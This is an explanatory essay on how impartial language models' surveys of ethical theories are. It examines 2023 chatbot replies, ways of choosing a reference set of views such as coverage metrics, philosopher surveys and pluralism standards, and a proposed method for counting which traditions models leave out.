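# How impartial is a language model's list of moral theories?

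## What a language model does when it surveys moral theories

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to a prompt, using patterns in the very large body of writing its developers trained it on. People ask chatbots that run on these models moral questions, such as whether to report a friend, whether to move a parent into a care home, or whether eating meat is wrong. One common style of reply sets out what several ethical theories imply about the question and leaves the verdict to the reader. Such a reply is a survey of moral theories. It typically covers consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics ("the usual three theories").

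Every survey of moral theories includes some views and omits others, lists them in some order, and describes each in particular words. Any of these choices can favour one view over another, even if the survey looks impartial because it contains no verdict.

### A specimen from 2023

*WizardLM* (2023), a paper about training a model to follow complicated instructions, includes a complete example in an appendix. The researchers collected 218 test instructions covering 29 skills, and they illustrated the skill "ethics" with four models' replies to a single prompt. The prompt asked for the main ethical theories, an application of at least two of them to a dilemma, and a way to evaluate their strengths and weaknesses.

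One reply, from OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, lists consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, defines each in two or three sentences, and then includes a dilemma of its own. A doctor has one dose of a life-saving drug and two patients who urgently need it, an elderly person with several health problems and a young child who is otherwise well. According to the reply, a consequentialist would probably give the dose to the child, who has more years to gain and less risk of complications. A deontologist might follow the rule of treating the neediest patient first, whatever the patient's age. A virtue ethicist would weigh age, health and chances of recovery and do what is most compassionate and just. The reply ends with the remark that evaluating theories depends on a range of factors.

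The other three replies draw on the same few theories. The paper's own model and Alpaca, a model from Stanford University, both give the usual three. Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, gives only virtue ethics and deontology, leaving out any theory that judges acts by their results.

This is a narrow, historical example. The prompt was a request for "the main" theories, which invites a short, conventional list. A user who had simply described the two patients might have got a different reply. The researchers also used a sampling setting that lets the same prompt produce different text on another run, so each reply is only one of several possible replies.

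The nearest counterpart from 2026 is a mock paper, *VET: A Solution to Moral Philosophy* (Segerie, 2026), which credits its text to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, "with prompting by" Segerie. It lists five theories (the usual three, care ethics and contractualism), then proposes that people do whatever Claude thinks has the best "vibes". Because the paper is meant to be funny and we don't have the prompt, it is poor evidence of how a newer model answers an ordinary question, but it does show that such a model can produce a wider list.

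### The theories and traditions

Nobody can judge what these lists leave out without some acquaintance with the candidates.

Consequentialists judge an act by its outcome alone. The best known are the utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one with the greatest net balance of good over bad for everyone affected. They count each person's welfare equally, as *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) notes in its definition. Rule consequentialists judge acts by rules, and choose the rules whose general acceptance would produce the greatest expected welfare, in the wording of *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026).

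Deontologists hold that a duty can forbid an act even when the act would do more good than harm. In Immanuel Kant's version, an act is wrong if one cannot will its underlying principle as a universal law, or if it treats a rational being merely as a means. *OMIT the Action* (2026) condenses this version into an instruction for a model. Other deontologists, such as W. D. Ross, recognise several duties, including a duty to do good.

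Virtue ethicists start from character. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning in language models, says their central question is what kind of person one should be, and defines a virtue as a stable disposition to perceive, feel and act in certain ways. Courage, for instance, lies between cowardice and recklessness. Finding that middle in a given situation takes practical wisdom. A trait is a virtue because it contributes to a flourishing life.

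Contractualism, associated with T. M. Scanlon, is the view that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. The act must be justifiable to each person it affects, considered individually. Contractarianism, associated with David Gauthier, is the view that moral rules are those that self-interested people would agree to for mutual advantage. Writers confuse the two. For example, *MET* (2026), a study of moral reasoning in several languages, uses "contractarianism" for a test of justifiability to all affected parties under fair conditions, which is much closer to Scanlon's view than to Gauthier's.

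Care ethicists think morality is mainly about attending and responding to the needs of particular people, especially when one person depends on another. Nel Noddings, whose version *OMIT the Action* uses, starts from the relation between the person who cares and the person cared for. General rules and total welfare matter much less in this view.

Confucian ethics began with Confucius in China around 500 BCE and continued through successors, such as Mencius and Xunzi, who disagreed with one another. Confucians hold that people become good by cultivating humaneness and practising the proper forms of conduct for their roles, such as child, parent, official or friend. They think concern for others starts in the family and extends outward.

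The two theories from religious ethics that philosophers discuss most often are divine command theory and natural law theory. According to divine command theory, an act is obligatory because God commands it. Natural law theorists draw on Thomas Aquinas and have shaped much Catholic teaching. They hold that some things are good for humans by nature, such as life, knowledge and living in society, and that reason can discover these goods and the duties that follow from them.

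Ubuntu is a southern African tradition, often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other persons. Its adherents value conduct that builds community and shows fellow-feeling, and they believe that people become fully human together with others.

These items include both theories and traditions. Act utilitarianism is a theory, a single claim about what makes acts right. Confucian ethics and Ubuntu are traditions, continuing bodies of thought and practice that may contain several theories, so a one-sentence summary of a tradition leaves out more.

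### Selection, arrangement and description

A survey can favour some views through selection (which views it lists), arrangement (their order, the space each receives and which one it ends with) and description (the terms it uses for each view). ChatGPT's doctor case contains examples of all three.

The answer's selection of theories leaves out considerations that other theorists would raise. A care ethicist might ask which of the two patients this doctor has been looking after, who depends on each of them, and what the doctor owes to the one who goes without the drug. A contractualist would look for a principle that neither patient could reasonably reject, and might find that the elderly patient has a fair complaint against any rule that ranks people by the years they have left. A natural law theorist might accept that one patient will die without the drug, but reject any reasoning that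 treats an old life as worth less than a young one. Some of these considerations might lead to the same choice of patient as a theory already listed, but they would give the reader different reasons to weigh.

A language model also selects among individual principles, not just whole theories. Medical ethicists have argued for years about how to share out scarce treatment. *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage* describes, among other principles, treating the sickest first and rewarding people for their benefit to others, including past volunteering. *On value compatibility*, which discusses healthcare in pandemics, adds equal moral concern, background justice and reciprocity. ChatGPT's answer uses benefit and medical need and hardly discusses the other principles. It does not mention drawing lots, one obvious way to respect two people with equal claims.

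Human writers also have to choose which theories to include, and their choices differ, so even a short list that its author would call standard reflects a choice. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) uses two theories and concedes that they miss some of the nuance in moral philosophy. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls the usual three "the three predominant frameworks in normative ethics". The textbook chapter *Moral Theories* adds care ethics as a fourth. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* uses five frameworks, and *MET* gives its models eight approaches, including rights-based and pragmatic ethics. *AI Ethics and Social Norms* (2025) lists six, including Confucianism, Indigenous ethics and existentialism, but omits care ethics and both contract theories.

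The arrangement of ChatGPT's answer is harder to fault, at least by length. Each theory gets between 105 and 110 words for its definition and application together. But the arrangement may favor virtue ethics, which comes last and gets about 70 words in the doctor case, compared with roughly 55 for each of its rivals. The answer's final sentence then proposes judging theories partly by whether they "promote overall human flourishing", and flourishing is the standard that virtue ethicists themselves use. The arrangement may instead favor consequentialism, which comes first and is the only theory whose application names a patient, so a hurried reader might take the child to be the answer. Only an experiment on readers could settle which of these effects is real, if either is.

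The 2026 parody is a plainer case of uneven space. Its opening list gives care ethics and contractualism one line each. Two tables then compare theories across eleven dilemmas. The first has columns for the usual three theories, and the second adds one for the "vibes" proposal, but neither has a column for care ethics or contractualism. A count of the theories in the opening list would therefore give five, although the tables compare only three of them.

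ChatGPT's answer does worst on description, and it treats deontology least fairly. It explains the theory four times by what the theory disregards, in phrases such as "regardless of the consequences". It never describes consequentialists as acting regardless of promises or rights, although a critic could. The duty it picks for the case, priority to whoever needs the drug more urgently, is also an odd choice, because both patients need it urgently and nothing in the case suggests that either needs it more. This makes the deontologist seem indifferent to results and unable to give a usable answer here. A Kantian would more likely have talked about the equal standing of the two patients and whether choosing by life expectancy respects it. The answer presents the virtue ethicist more favorably. The facts to weigh are much the same as the consequentialist's, but the answer presents them with the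 words "compassionate and just", which hardly anyone would want to argue against.

A description can also be wrong. Alpaca's reply classifies utilitarianism as a form of deontology. It then describes a doctor who must choose between treating a pregnant woman and treating her fetus, and claims that virtue ethics favors whichever has the stronger moral character. Virtue ethicists assess the character of the person acting, here the doctor, not the merit of the patients. A newcomer given this description would have good reason to dismiss virtue ethics.

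Subtler slants appear in careful work. In a passage meant only to define terms, *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* contrasts the "rigid algorithms" of deontology and utilitarianism with the sensitivity to nuance that virtue ethics develops. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* introduces utilitarianism as a cost-benefit analysis and soon notes that critics accuse consequentialism of justifying troubling acts. Both remarks are defensible as philosophy, but they slant the introduction. The parody's slant is in its grammar. Each of its five definitions begins "Select the action", which suits utilitarianism but turns virtue ethics, which is concerned with habits, feelings and education, into another rule for choosing between options.

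### Why the slant is hard to see

When models state a verdict and their reasons, a reader can disagree with them. Opper's *Which ethical framework makes the most sense*, on a software vendor's website, is a debate in which six recent models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, chose among five theories. Virtue ethics won by five votes to one. Kimi K2.5 cast the dissenting vote, objecting that practical wisdom offers no clear procedure when honesty and compassion conflict. Gemini 3.1 Pro abandoned rule utilitarianism after Claude argued that the theory collapses into either act-by-act calculation or worship of rules. But the question supplied the five options, which left out contractualism, Confucian ethics and every religious view. The transcript shows that care ethics received no votes, but nothing in it would alert a reader who had not heard of contractualism that the theory was missing.

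Some ways of favouring a view take more knowledge to notice than others. Anyone who looks can see the order of the theories and the length given to each. A reader has to know a theory fairly well to notice that it is described poorly, and has to know that a theory exists to notice that it is missing. The people who ask a chatbot for the main ethical theories mostly don't know which others exist. ChatGPT introduces its list with the word "including", so readers can tell that there are more theories, but not which ones or whether any of them would bear on the doctor's choice. It is easy to ask the model what it left out, but this occurs mainly to readers who already suspect an omission.

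People who write medical guidelines have a similar problem. *From implicit assumptions to explicit ethics*, an assessment of recommendations on digital technology in rheumatology, finds an unstated utilitarian tilt in the documents it examines. It accepts better health across a population as a legitimate goal, but objects that guidelines which adopt a framework without saying so deny the people affected any chance to deliberate about the trade-offs. The paper discusses documents written by experts and does not measure what readers noticed. Its argument still applies fairly directly to surveys, perhaps more strongly, because a guideline is at least openly a recommendation.

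A model's list of moral theories can be slanted without anyone intending it. The slant can come from the texts its developers trained it on, the word "main" in a prompt, or chance in a single sample, and it matters just as much to the reader in each case. A developer may sincerely want a neutral chatbot and still release one that never mentions Confucian ethics unless asked.

A model can raise suspicion of a motive just by giving a survey instead of a verdict. In an essay for Ethics & International Affairs, a writer recounts asking ChatGPT, in separate chats, whether it is ethical for a country to make nuclear threats. For one country, ChatGPT answered flatly that such threats are unethical. For the United States, it disclaimed any personal opinion and listed debates about nuclear ethics. Two chats are too few to show that the model, or the company behind it, favours the United States, but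 they suggest a test. Someone could ask the same question many times, changing only the country's name, and count how often each country gets a verdict and how often it gets a survey.

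## Choosing what an impartial survey should represent

Any list of moral theories short enough to read leaves something out, so an omission alone doesn't show bias. Someone who calls a survey biased has to say which views it should have included. Those views are the reference set, and much of the disagreement about whether the usual three theories are a fair selection is about what belongs in that set.

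### Coverage and validity

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, review research on how models should handle human disagreement, and they give two formulas for comparing an answer with a reference set. If M is the set of views in the model's answer and H is the reference set, then:

coverage = |M ∩ H| ÷ |H|

validity = |M ∩ H| ÷ |M|

Both fractions have the same numerator, the number of views that appear in both the answer and the reference set. Coverage falls when the answer omits a view in the reference set, and validity falls when it includes one from outside the set. Wu and Bodhwani want evaluators to report both numbers because a model could raise its coverage just by listing more views, including some that nobody holds.

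Suppose three people judge the same surveys against different reference sets. The first uses the usual three theories. The second adds contractualism and contractarianism, which makes five. The third also adds care ethics, Confucian ethics, Ubuntu, Buddhist ethics and Islamic ethics, which makes ten. The table gives their results for three lists. The first list has the usual three theories. The second, Vicuna's 2023 reply, has only virtue ethics and deontology. The third, the opening list of the 2026 parody, has the usual three plus care ethics and contractualism.

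| List | Three-option set | Five-option set | Ten-option set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna's two theories | coverage 2/3, validity 2/2 | coverage 2/5, validity 2/2 | coverage 2/10, validity 2/2 |
| The usual three theories | coverage 3/3, validity 3/3 | coverage 3/5, validity 3/3 | coverage 3/10, validity 3/3 |
| The parody's five theories | coverage 3/3, validity 3/5 | coverage 4/5, validity 4/5 | coverage 5/10, validity 5/5 |

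The usual three theories score 100%, 60% or 30% for coverage, depending on which set of theories they are compared with. The choice of set has a less obvious effect on the parody's list. Under the three-option set, its care ethics and contractualism count as mistakes, so the widest list loses marks for including theories that a narrow view of ethics leaves out.

These fractions look more exact than they are. Models answer in prose, so someone has to judge by meaning whether a paragraph on "utilitarianism" counts as a match for "consequentialism". The size of the reference set also depends on how finely its compiler divides the field. Wu and Bodhwani point out that when perspectives are weighted equally, splitting one into two can increase its influence although nobody's opinion has changed. Similarly, if the compiler treats contractualism and contractarianism as two versions of one theory,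 the set shrinks from five theories to four, and the usual three cover 3/4 of it instead of 3/5. Both formulas also ignore how well the answer describes each view, so Alpaca's reply, which classified utilitarianism under deontology, could get the same scores as ChatGPT's.

The arithmetic is still useful because the judge must produce a reference set to do it. Four standards for choosing that set have serious support: what moral philosophers hold, what people worldwide believe, the range of reasonable answers, and what the adherents of each view would accept.

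### What moral philosophers hold

It is natural to answer a request for "the main ethical theories" with the theories that philosophers take seriously, because they spend their careers looking for weak points in moral theories and the request uses the vocabulary of an academic subject. A survey can check philosophers' claims about how views are distributed among their colleagues. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *What Philosophers Believe*, David Bourget and David Chalmers, who run the largest survey of the profession, observe that philosophers already appeal to such claims when they argue about which views deserve attention.

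In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers 100 questions. One was "Normative ethics: deontology, consequentialism, or virtue ethics?", which 1,741 people answered. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32% deontology and 31% consequentialism, while 34% fell under "other". The figures add up to more than 100% because respondents could endorse several answers. 25% endorsed only virtue ethics, 20% only deontology and 21% only consequentialism.

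At first sight, this strongly supports listing the usual three theories. They have roughly equal followings, none is close to a majority, and a list like Vicuna's leaves out a view that nearly a third of respondents favour.

But using the results to defend the usual three theories is partly circular, because the question listed those three as the named options. A follower of Scanlon had to choose deontology, choose "other" or skip the question, so the results can't show how many philosophers prefer contractualism or whether it should have been an option.

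The three single-theory shares and the "other" share add up to 100%, which suggests that the "other" third of respondents includes everyone who combined theories, not just philosophers who hold some fourth theory. If the people who combined theories chose two or three of the named ones, the published percentages imply that 77% to 83% of respondents endorsed at least one of the three and 17% to 23% endorsed none. Those who endorsed none could include contractualists, care ethicists, people who reject theories altogether and people who disliked the question.

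A three-way choice may hide other common views. On another question in the survey, 34% of 984 respondents leaned towards moral particularism, the view that right and wrong in a particular case don't depend on general principles. ChatGPT's list omitted particularism. Consequentialism has about as large a following, although the two figures come from different questions and particularism is a view about moral principles in general, not a rival formula for right action.

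The main difficulty is deciding who counts as a philosopher. Daily Nous describes the respondents as mainly from North America, Europe and Australasia. Only 19% leaned towards theism, against 67% for atheism. The forum post *2020 philpapers survey results* reports that the 2009 survey went to leading doctoral departments in English-speaking countries, plus ten others that the organisers judged comparably strong in analytic philosophy. Bourget and Chalmers widened the target population for 2020. Even so, a reference set that relies on these respondents will include little religious ethics, and few of them would claim to be specialists in Confucian or Islamic thought. The standard therefore suits a survey that claims to represent English-language academic philosophy, but not one that claims to represent ethics as a whole.

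### What people in the world believe

Most people who use chatbots are not philosophers, and most people who have thought hard about how to live have done so within a religion or a way of life, without adopting a theory. A survey could aim to represent them. The best argument for this standard is based on equal respect. A chatbot with users in every country shouldn't treat the moral outlook of a billion people as secondary to that of a few thousand academics.

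Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, describe one way to turn this idea into a rule. With n people and k places on the list, any sufficiently like-minded group of at least n/k people is entitled to representation. A list with five places would have to represent every such group that makes up at least a fifth of the population, and a list with ten places every such group that makes up at least a tenth. They stress that the rule represents people rather than ideas, so a position is included because enough people hold it, regardless of how good the arguments for it are.

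This would change the usual list greatly. Islamic ethics would have a strong claim to one of ten places, provided the world's Muslims are like-minded enough to count as one group. Contractualism would probably have no claim, since its committed adherents mostly work in universities.

Choosing which population to represent is difficult. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, discuss a related aim, distributional pluralism, under which a model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population would. They ask whose views a general product such as ChatGPT should match, but have no answer. They also note that for many open-ended questions there is no data on how often people would give each response. Such data is especially scarce for moral theories. Pollsters ask people about their religion, or about particular acts such as abortion, but hardly ever whether they are deontologists.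 Surveys of what the public expects from chatbots on religion come closer, though expecting a chatbot to mention a tradition is different from believing in it. Religion is also an uncertain guide to how a person reasons. A Catholic may think about abortion in terms of natural law and about traffic policy much as a utilitarian would.

A survey could also match the world's average and still misrepresent everyone. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equal-sized groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' figures gets the overall 50% right but is badly wrong about both groups. In another of their examples, people divide 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The prediction misplaces only 10% of the total, but it leaves out an answer that one person in ten gave.

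More fundamentally, popularity is weak evidence about ethics. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a model that matches a population's opinions will repeat the common ones more often, even when they are harmful. Unpopular arguments can also be good, and readers may need a survey most for the arguments they wouldn't hear in their own communities.

### The range of reasonable answers

Sorensen and colleagues also define Overton pluralism, the aim that comes closest to what a survey of moral theories seems to be for. They call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. The Overton window of a question is the set of all its reasonable answers. (Political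 scientists use the phrase for the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time.) A response is Overton-pluralistic if it contains everything in the window, and a model is Overton-pluralistic if it responds that way to questions generally. Developers may add restrictions, for example to exclude dangerous answers.

Under this definition, an answer can be reasonable because of either the evidence for it or the number of people who accept it. Contractualism could qualify because its arguments are strong and Islamic ethics because it has many followers, so the standard avoids the worst exclusions that come from counting only how many philosophers, or how many people, accept a view. Sorensen and colleagues also argue that a response with several conflicting judgments encourages people to deliberate, while a model that gives one reasonable answer may have picked it arbitrarily.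 Researchers have begun to train models to give this kind of response, for example in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026).

The result then depends on which views count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest asking a population a question, grouping similar responses, and then polling people on which groups are reasonable, with some minimum level of support. The choice of minimum determines much of the result. A minimum of 20% would exclude most traditions, while 1% would admit so many that the survey would become a catalogue. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) use a related term from the political philosopher John Rawls, "reasonable pluralism", and remark that he deliberately left "reasonable" vague. As Stray and colleagues note, Wikipedia's editors face the same problem when they decide which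 positions are too fringe to include, but a chatbot has to decide this for any question that anyone might type.

A survey that covers too narrow a range of views excludes serious ones. Fisher and colleagues expect that too wide a range would make answers so long that they overload the reader, and would lead to "both-sidesism", in which a weak view gains credibility by appearing next to strong ones. Sorensen and colleagues propose stating the level of support or certainty with each answer, though they thought the models of 2024 did this poorly.

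The definition is harder to apply to moral theories, because it concerns answers to a question and a theory is not an answer. In the doctor's case from 2023, the reasonable answers might be to treat the child, to treat the elderly patient, or to draw lots. Adding five more theories that all favour the child to ChatGPT's reply would not widen the range of answers, yet two deontologists might disagree, one favouring lots and the other the elderly patient. The range of answers is enough for someone who only wants to know what to do, but someone who wants to think the matter through needs the range of reasons, and two theories that both favour the child may give quite different ones. The reference set for a survey of moral theories should therefore contain distinct reasons as well as distinct answers, which makes it harder to compile than a set of political positions.

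### Acceptance by the adherents of each view

The remaining standard is that a survey treats a view fairly if the people who hold that view accept what the survey contains about it. John Stuart Mill thought that people should meet opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form", and adherents are well placed to notice when a survey presents their view in a weaker one. Asking them can reveal flawed descriptions that checking coverage would miss. For example, a panel of Kantians could judge whether ChatGPT's repeated "regardless of the consequences" is fair to them.

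Nobody appears to have run such a panel on moral theories, but Stray and colleagues did something similar for American politics. They define a politically neutral answer as the point of maximum equal approval. To find it, they first discard any answer if another would win more approval from one side without losing any from the other. They then pick the remaining answer with the most nearly equal approval from the two sides.

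The researchers chose 20 controversial issues, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers, and collected ten questions on each, ranging in tone from neutral to angry, from Reddit posts. Five models (GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick) answered all 200 questions in their default manner. GPT 5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer. The balanced answers gave each side a paragraph of equal length, put each side first equally often, and ended with a paragraph on the trade-offs. The researchers then recruited 7,434 people in the United States, who each stated a position on four issues and read one answer on each. They rated each answer on seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response", without knowing which model wrote it.

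The table gives average approval ratings, not the percentage of people who approve. On the rating scale, 0 means "strongly disagree", 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means "agree".

| Kind of answer | More conservative side | More liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
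| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |

On average, the two sides approved of the balanced answers almost equally, and neither liked them much less than answers written entirely in its favor. The balanced answers were the point of maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, and no other kind of answer was on more than 15%. But on abortion, approval on the conservative side was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the conservative one. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to people who object to the other side appearing at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that there were "not two sides of this coin".

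Only 4% of the ratings of balanced answers were strongly negative (an average of 0.25 or less over the seven statements), compared with 14% for the one-sided answers. The researchers had a language model sort the written comments of these dissatisfied readers. Of the comments on balanced answers, 45% complained that the answer was one-sided or unbalanced, almost as high as the 49% for the models' default answers. If participants saw each kind of answer about equally often, the 45% amounts to fewer than 70 comments out of roughly 3,700 ratings, so it describes a small and unusual group. Still, these comments are a reason not to treat complaints as proof of bias. Stray and colleagues cite the "hostile media effect", the tendency of people with strong opinions to see even-handed coverage as biased against them. But some of the complaints may have been right, since two paragraphs of equal length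 can contain arguments of unequal strength.

The study is good evidence that people who disagree about politics can accept the same description of their dispute. It is much weaker evidence about moral theories. Each issue in the study had two sides, and almost everyone could say which side they were on. A question about ethics may involve ten traditions, and a typical reader holds none of the theories in the survey. Such a reader might approve of an answer that misdescribes virtue ethics. The researchers would have to recruit virtue ethicists, Confucians, contractualists and so on, so they would need a reference set before they could start. Stray and colleagues recognise this problem in politics, where they chose the issues and sides themselves and concede that who merits inclusion as a side "may itself be contested". Acceptance by adherents is therefore a standard for describing the views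 already on the list, but it can't determine which views should be there.

It can also conflict with coverage. Stray and colleagues point out that adding one group's perspective may lower another group's approval, whereas a measure of Overton pluralism can only improve as an answer covers more of the Overton window. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier study found a moderate negative correlation between models' scores for Overton coverage and political neutrality, so improving a model on one of these measures may not improve it on the other.

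### The argument that neutrality is impossible

A sceptic might say that having to choose standards proves that impartiality is an illusion, so nobody has grounds to prefer one list to another. Fisher and colleagues make the fullest case that neutrality is impossible. They write about politics, but most of their argument also applies to moral theories.

They first argue that neutrality carries values of its own, because being neutral already favours tolerance and civility. Similarly, a survey of moral theories treats the question as one on which reasonable people differ, and a believer who thinks God has settled the matter would reject that premise. They also argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because the moderate position between left and right is a position too. Staying silent doesn't solve the problem, because it tends to favour whichever side is already stronger.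 For example, a survey that omits Ubuntu leaves it as little known as before.

They add that nobody can verify neutrality. If neutrality means neutral consequences, the consequences are too uncertain to measure, and if it means neutral intentions, nobody can fully know another person's intentions. Finally, there are technical obstacles. The texts and human ratings that developers use in training carry biases. And because a model's output varies by chance, a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased reply.

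Most of this is persuasive as an argument against perfect neutrality, but it doesn't show that all lists are equally partial. Fisher and colleagues don't draw that conclusion either. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and most of their paper is about ways to approximate it, such as presenting all reasonable views or openly labeling an answer's bias.

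The point about verification is also weaker for surveys than for governments. A reader can check whether a survey includes consequentialism by reading it, without predicting its effects or guessing what the developer wanted. Chance variation is a reason to collect many replies before judging a model, but a reader can still judge a single reply.

Some comparisons don't require agreement on a reference set. ChatGPT's list contains everything in Vicuna's list plus consequentialism, so its coverage is at least as high whatever reference set a judge prefers, and higher if that set includes consequentialism. A judge who considers consequentialism unacceptable could still object that ChatGPT's list has lower validity, but would have to defend that claim against the roughly one third of philosophers who lean towards the theory.

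The sceptic has a better case with lists that don't contain one another. A survey of the usual three theories better represents the views of the PhilPapers respondents, while a survey of Confucian, Islamic and Ubuntu ethics probably better represents what people around the world believe. No calculation can determine which of those matters more. That is a value judgment, and Fisher and colleagues are right that nobody can make it from a neutral standpoint.

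The argument does show that a charge of partiality is incomplete until the person making it names a standard. Readers can agree that a survey covers three of ten listed views even if they think the ten are badly chosen, and they can say which ones they would remove. A survey should also name its standard. "The main ethical theories" could mean the main theories in philosophy departments, in human life or in the argument at hand, and a list that is fair under one reading can be quite unfair under another.

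## Counting which traditions are left out

Anyone with a reference set can work out the coverage of a single answer. Vicuna's 2023 reply left out consequentialism, but one reply doesn't show that Vicuna usually did so. Finding out which traditions a model tends to omit requires questioning it many times and counting how often each one is missing.

### How to run the count

Researchers should choose the questions before seeing any answers, because afterwards they may be tempted to keep the ones that produced the most striking omissions. The questions should include both requests for a list, such as "What are the main ethical theories?", and ordinary dilemmas, such as whether to move a parent into a care home. Researchers should report the two kinds separately, since the word "main" invites a conventional list. Each tradition in the reference set also needs some questions to which it can add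 something distinctive. Omitting Confucian ethics matters more in an answer about ageing parents than in one about software licences.

The questions should not name any tradition, because the aim is to find out which ones the model brings up unprompted. A separate round of questions that do name traditions, such as "What would a care ethicist say about this?", shows whether the model knows about the ones it left out. If a model explains Ubuntu well when asked but never mentions it otherwise, the problem is how it selects traditions, since it already knows about this one.

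Developers can give a model standing instructions, called a system prompt, which users normally don't see. The person counting leaves the system prompt empty so that the results reflect the model rather than someone's instructions. But companies run their consumer chatbots with their own system prompts, so people who use those apps may get different lists, which can only be measured by testing the apps themselves.

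Each question then goes to the model several times, in a fresh chat each time, because its answers can vary. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 moral scenarios, three times each, and had them name the ethical framework behind each verdict. The framework changed between the three answers on 4 to 22 of the scenarios, depending on the model and its settings. Three of the five models ran at a setting that is supposed to remove randomness.

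Coding the answers is the hardest part. Researchers can record every tradition an answer names, but they need a rule for answers that describe a tradition without naming it. In one of Madur's examples, a parent steals food for hungry children, and the model DeepSeek-V3.1 defended the theft as a way to meet a "fundamental care obligation". One coder might file that under care ethics and another under deontology. Researchers should report results under both a strict rule, which counts only named traditions, and a loose one, which also counts recognisable descriptions. Two people should code a sample of answers independently and publish how often they agreed. If a language model does the coding, people should check a sample of its work by hand.

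Loose rules can also overstate coverage. *Insidious by Design* (2026), a study of bias in what models write about the Global South, discusses stories in which African characters show who they are mainly through family sacrifice and communal duty. It argues that these stories portray African life from an individualist viewpoint and don't represent the Ubuntu idea of a person at all. A coder who ticked "Ubuntu" at every mention of family duty would count these stories as covering Ubuntu.

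Suppose a counter asks 20 questions ten times each and gets 200 answers. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Tradition | Answers naming it, of 200 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | 196 | 98% | 95% to 99% |
| Care ethics | 40 | 20% | 15% to 26% |
| Confucian ethics | 6 | 3% | 1% to 6% |
| Ubuntu | 0 | 0% | 0% to 2% |

The interval shows how far chance could have moved the rate. A counter who repeated the whole exercise many times, and computed an interval each time, would find that about 95% of the intervals contained the model's true rate. The table uses Wilson's formula, which works better than the simplest textbook method when a rate is near 0% or 100%:

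interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For care ethics, p is 0.2 (the observed rate), n is 200 (the number of answers) and z is 1.96 (the value for 95% confidence). In the last row, 200 answers with no mention of Ubuntu are still compatible with a model that mentions it once in every 50 or 60 answers.

The formula assumes that the 200 answers are independent, but ten answers to the same question are not. If care ethics appeared in all ten answers to each of four questions about families and in none of the answers to the other sixteen, the counter would still have 40 mentions in 200 answers. For predicting answers to new questions, though, this is closer to 4 in 20, and the interval widens to roughly 8% to 42%. In that case, asking new questions helps much more than repeating the same ones. The counter should also publish the rate for each question, because a reader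 learns far more from "always on family questions, never elsewhere" than from "20%".

### The study nobody seems to have done

Searches of computer-science preprints found no study that applies this procedure to surveys of moral theories, and no published rates for how often a current model's survey includes care ethics, contractualism or Confucian ethics. Such a study might exist in a philosophy or medical journal. The available studies count something related.

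Mushtaq, Taj and colleagues (2025), in *WorldView-Bench*, come closest to such a count. They wrote 175 questions in seven fields of knowledge, let models answer in free text, and used a classifier to sort the content by cultural perspective. Their main score, normalised entropy, measures how evenly the content is spread, from 0% when it all comes from one perspective to 100% when every perspective gets an equal share. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 13% with no special instructions. An answer that drew 97% of its content from one of four perspectives and 1% from each of the others would score about 12%.

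The score rose to 26% when the researchers used a system prompt that called for several worldviews, and to 94% when several copies of the model, each assigned to a different culture, wrote the answer together. Because the researchers assigned the cultures, the 94% mostly shows that the copies followed instructions. The 13% for the default answers is more informative, and suggests that they drew very heavily on one perspective. But cultural perspectives aren't moral theories, so an answer that listed ten Western theories could score close to zero even though it would cover some reference sets very well. Entropy is also highest when every perspective gets an equal share, but a survey can reasonably give more space to a view that addresses the question more fully.

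The choice of categories can hide an omission. *Western, Religious or Spiritual* (2023), for example, sorts the moral justifications that models give into three groups: Western, Abrahamic, and spiritual or mystical. A researcher using this scheme could notice that a model never reasons in religious terms, but not that it never mentions virtue ethics, because the usual three theories all fall into the Western group.

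*Insidious by Design* also describes an omission in models' answers to a student who asks how African countries can develop. The answers are earnest, hedged and moderately critical of colonialism, but the paper finds them "almost entirely ignorant of the African intellectual tradition on the question". Such an answer can look balanced because it includes criticism of the West, even though that criticism also comes from Western writers. A list of moral theories could have the same defect if all the disagreement in it came from one canon.

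### Religion in everyday advice

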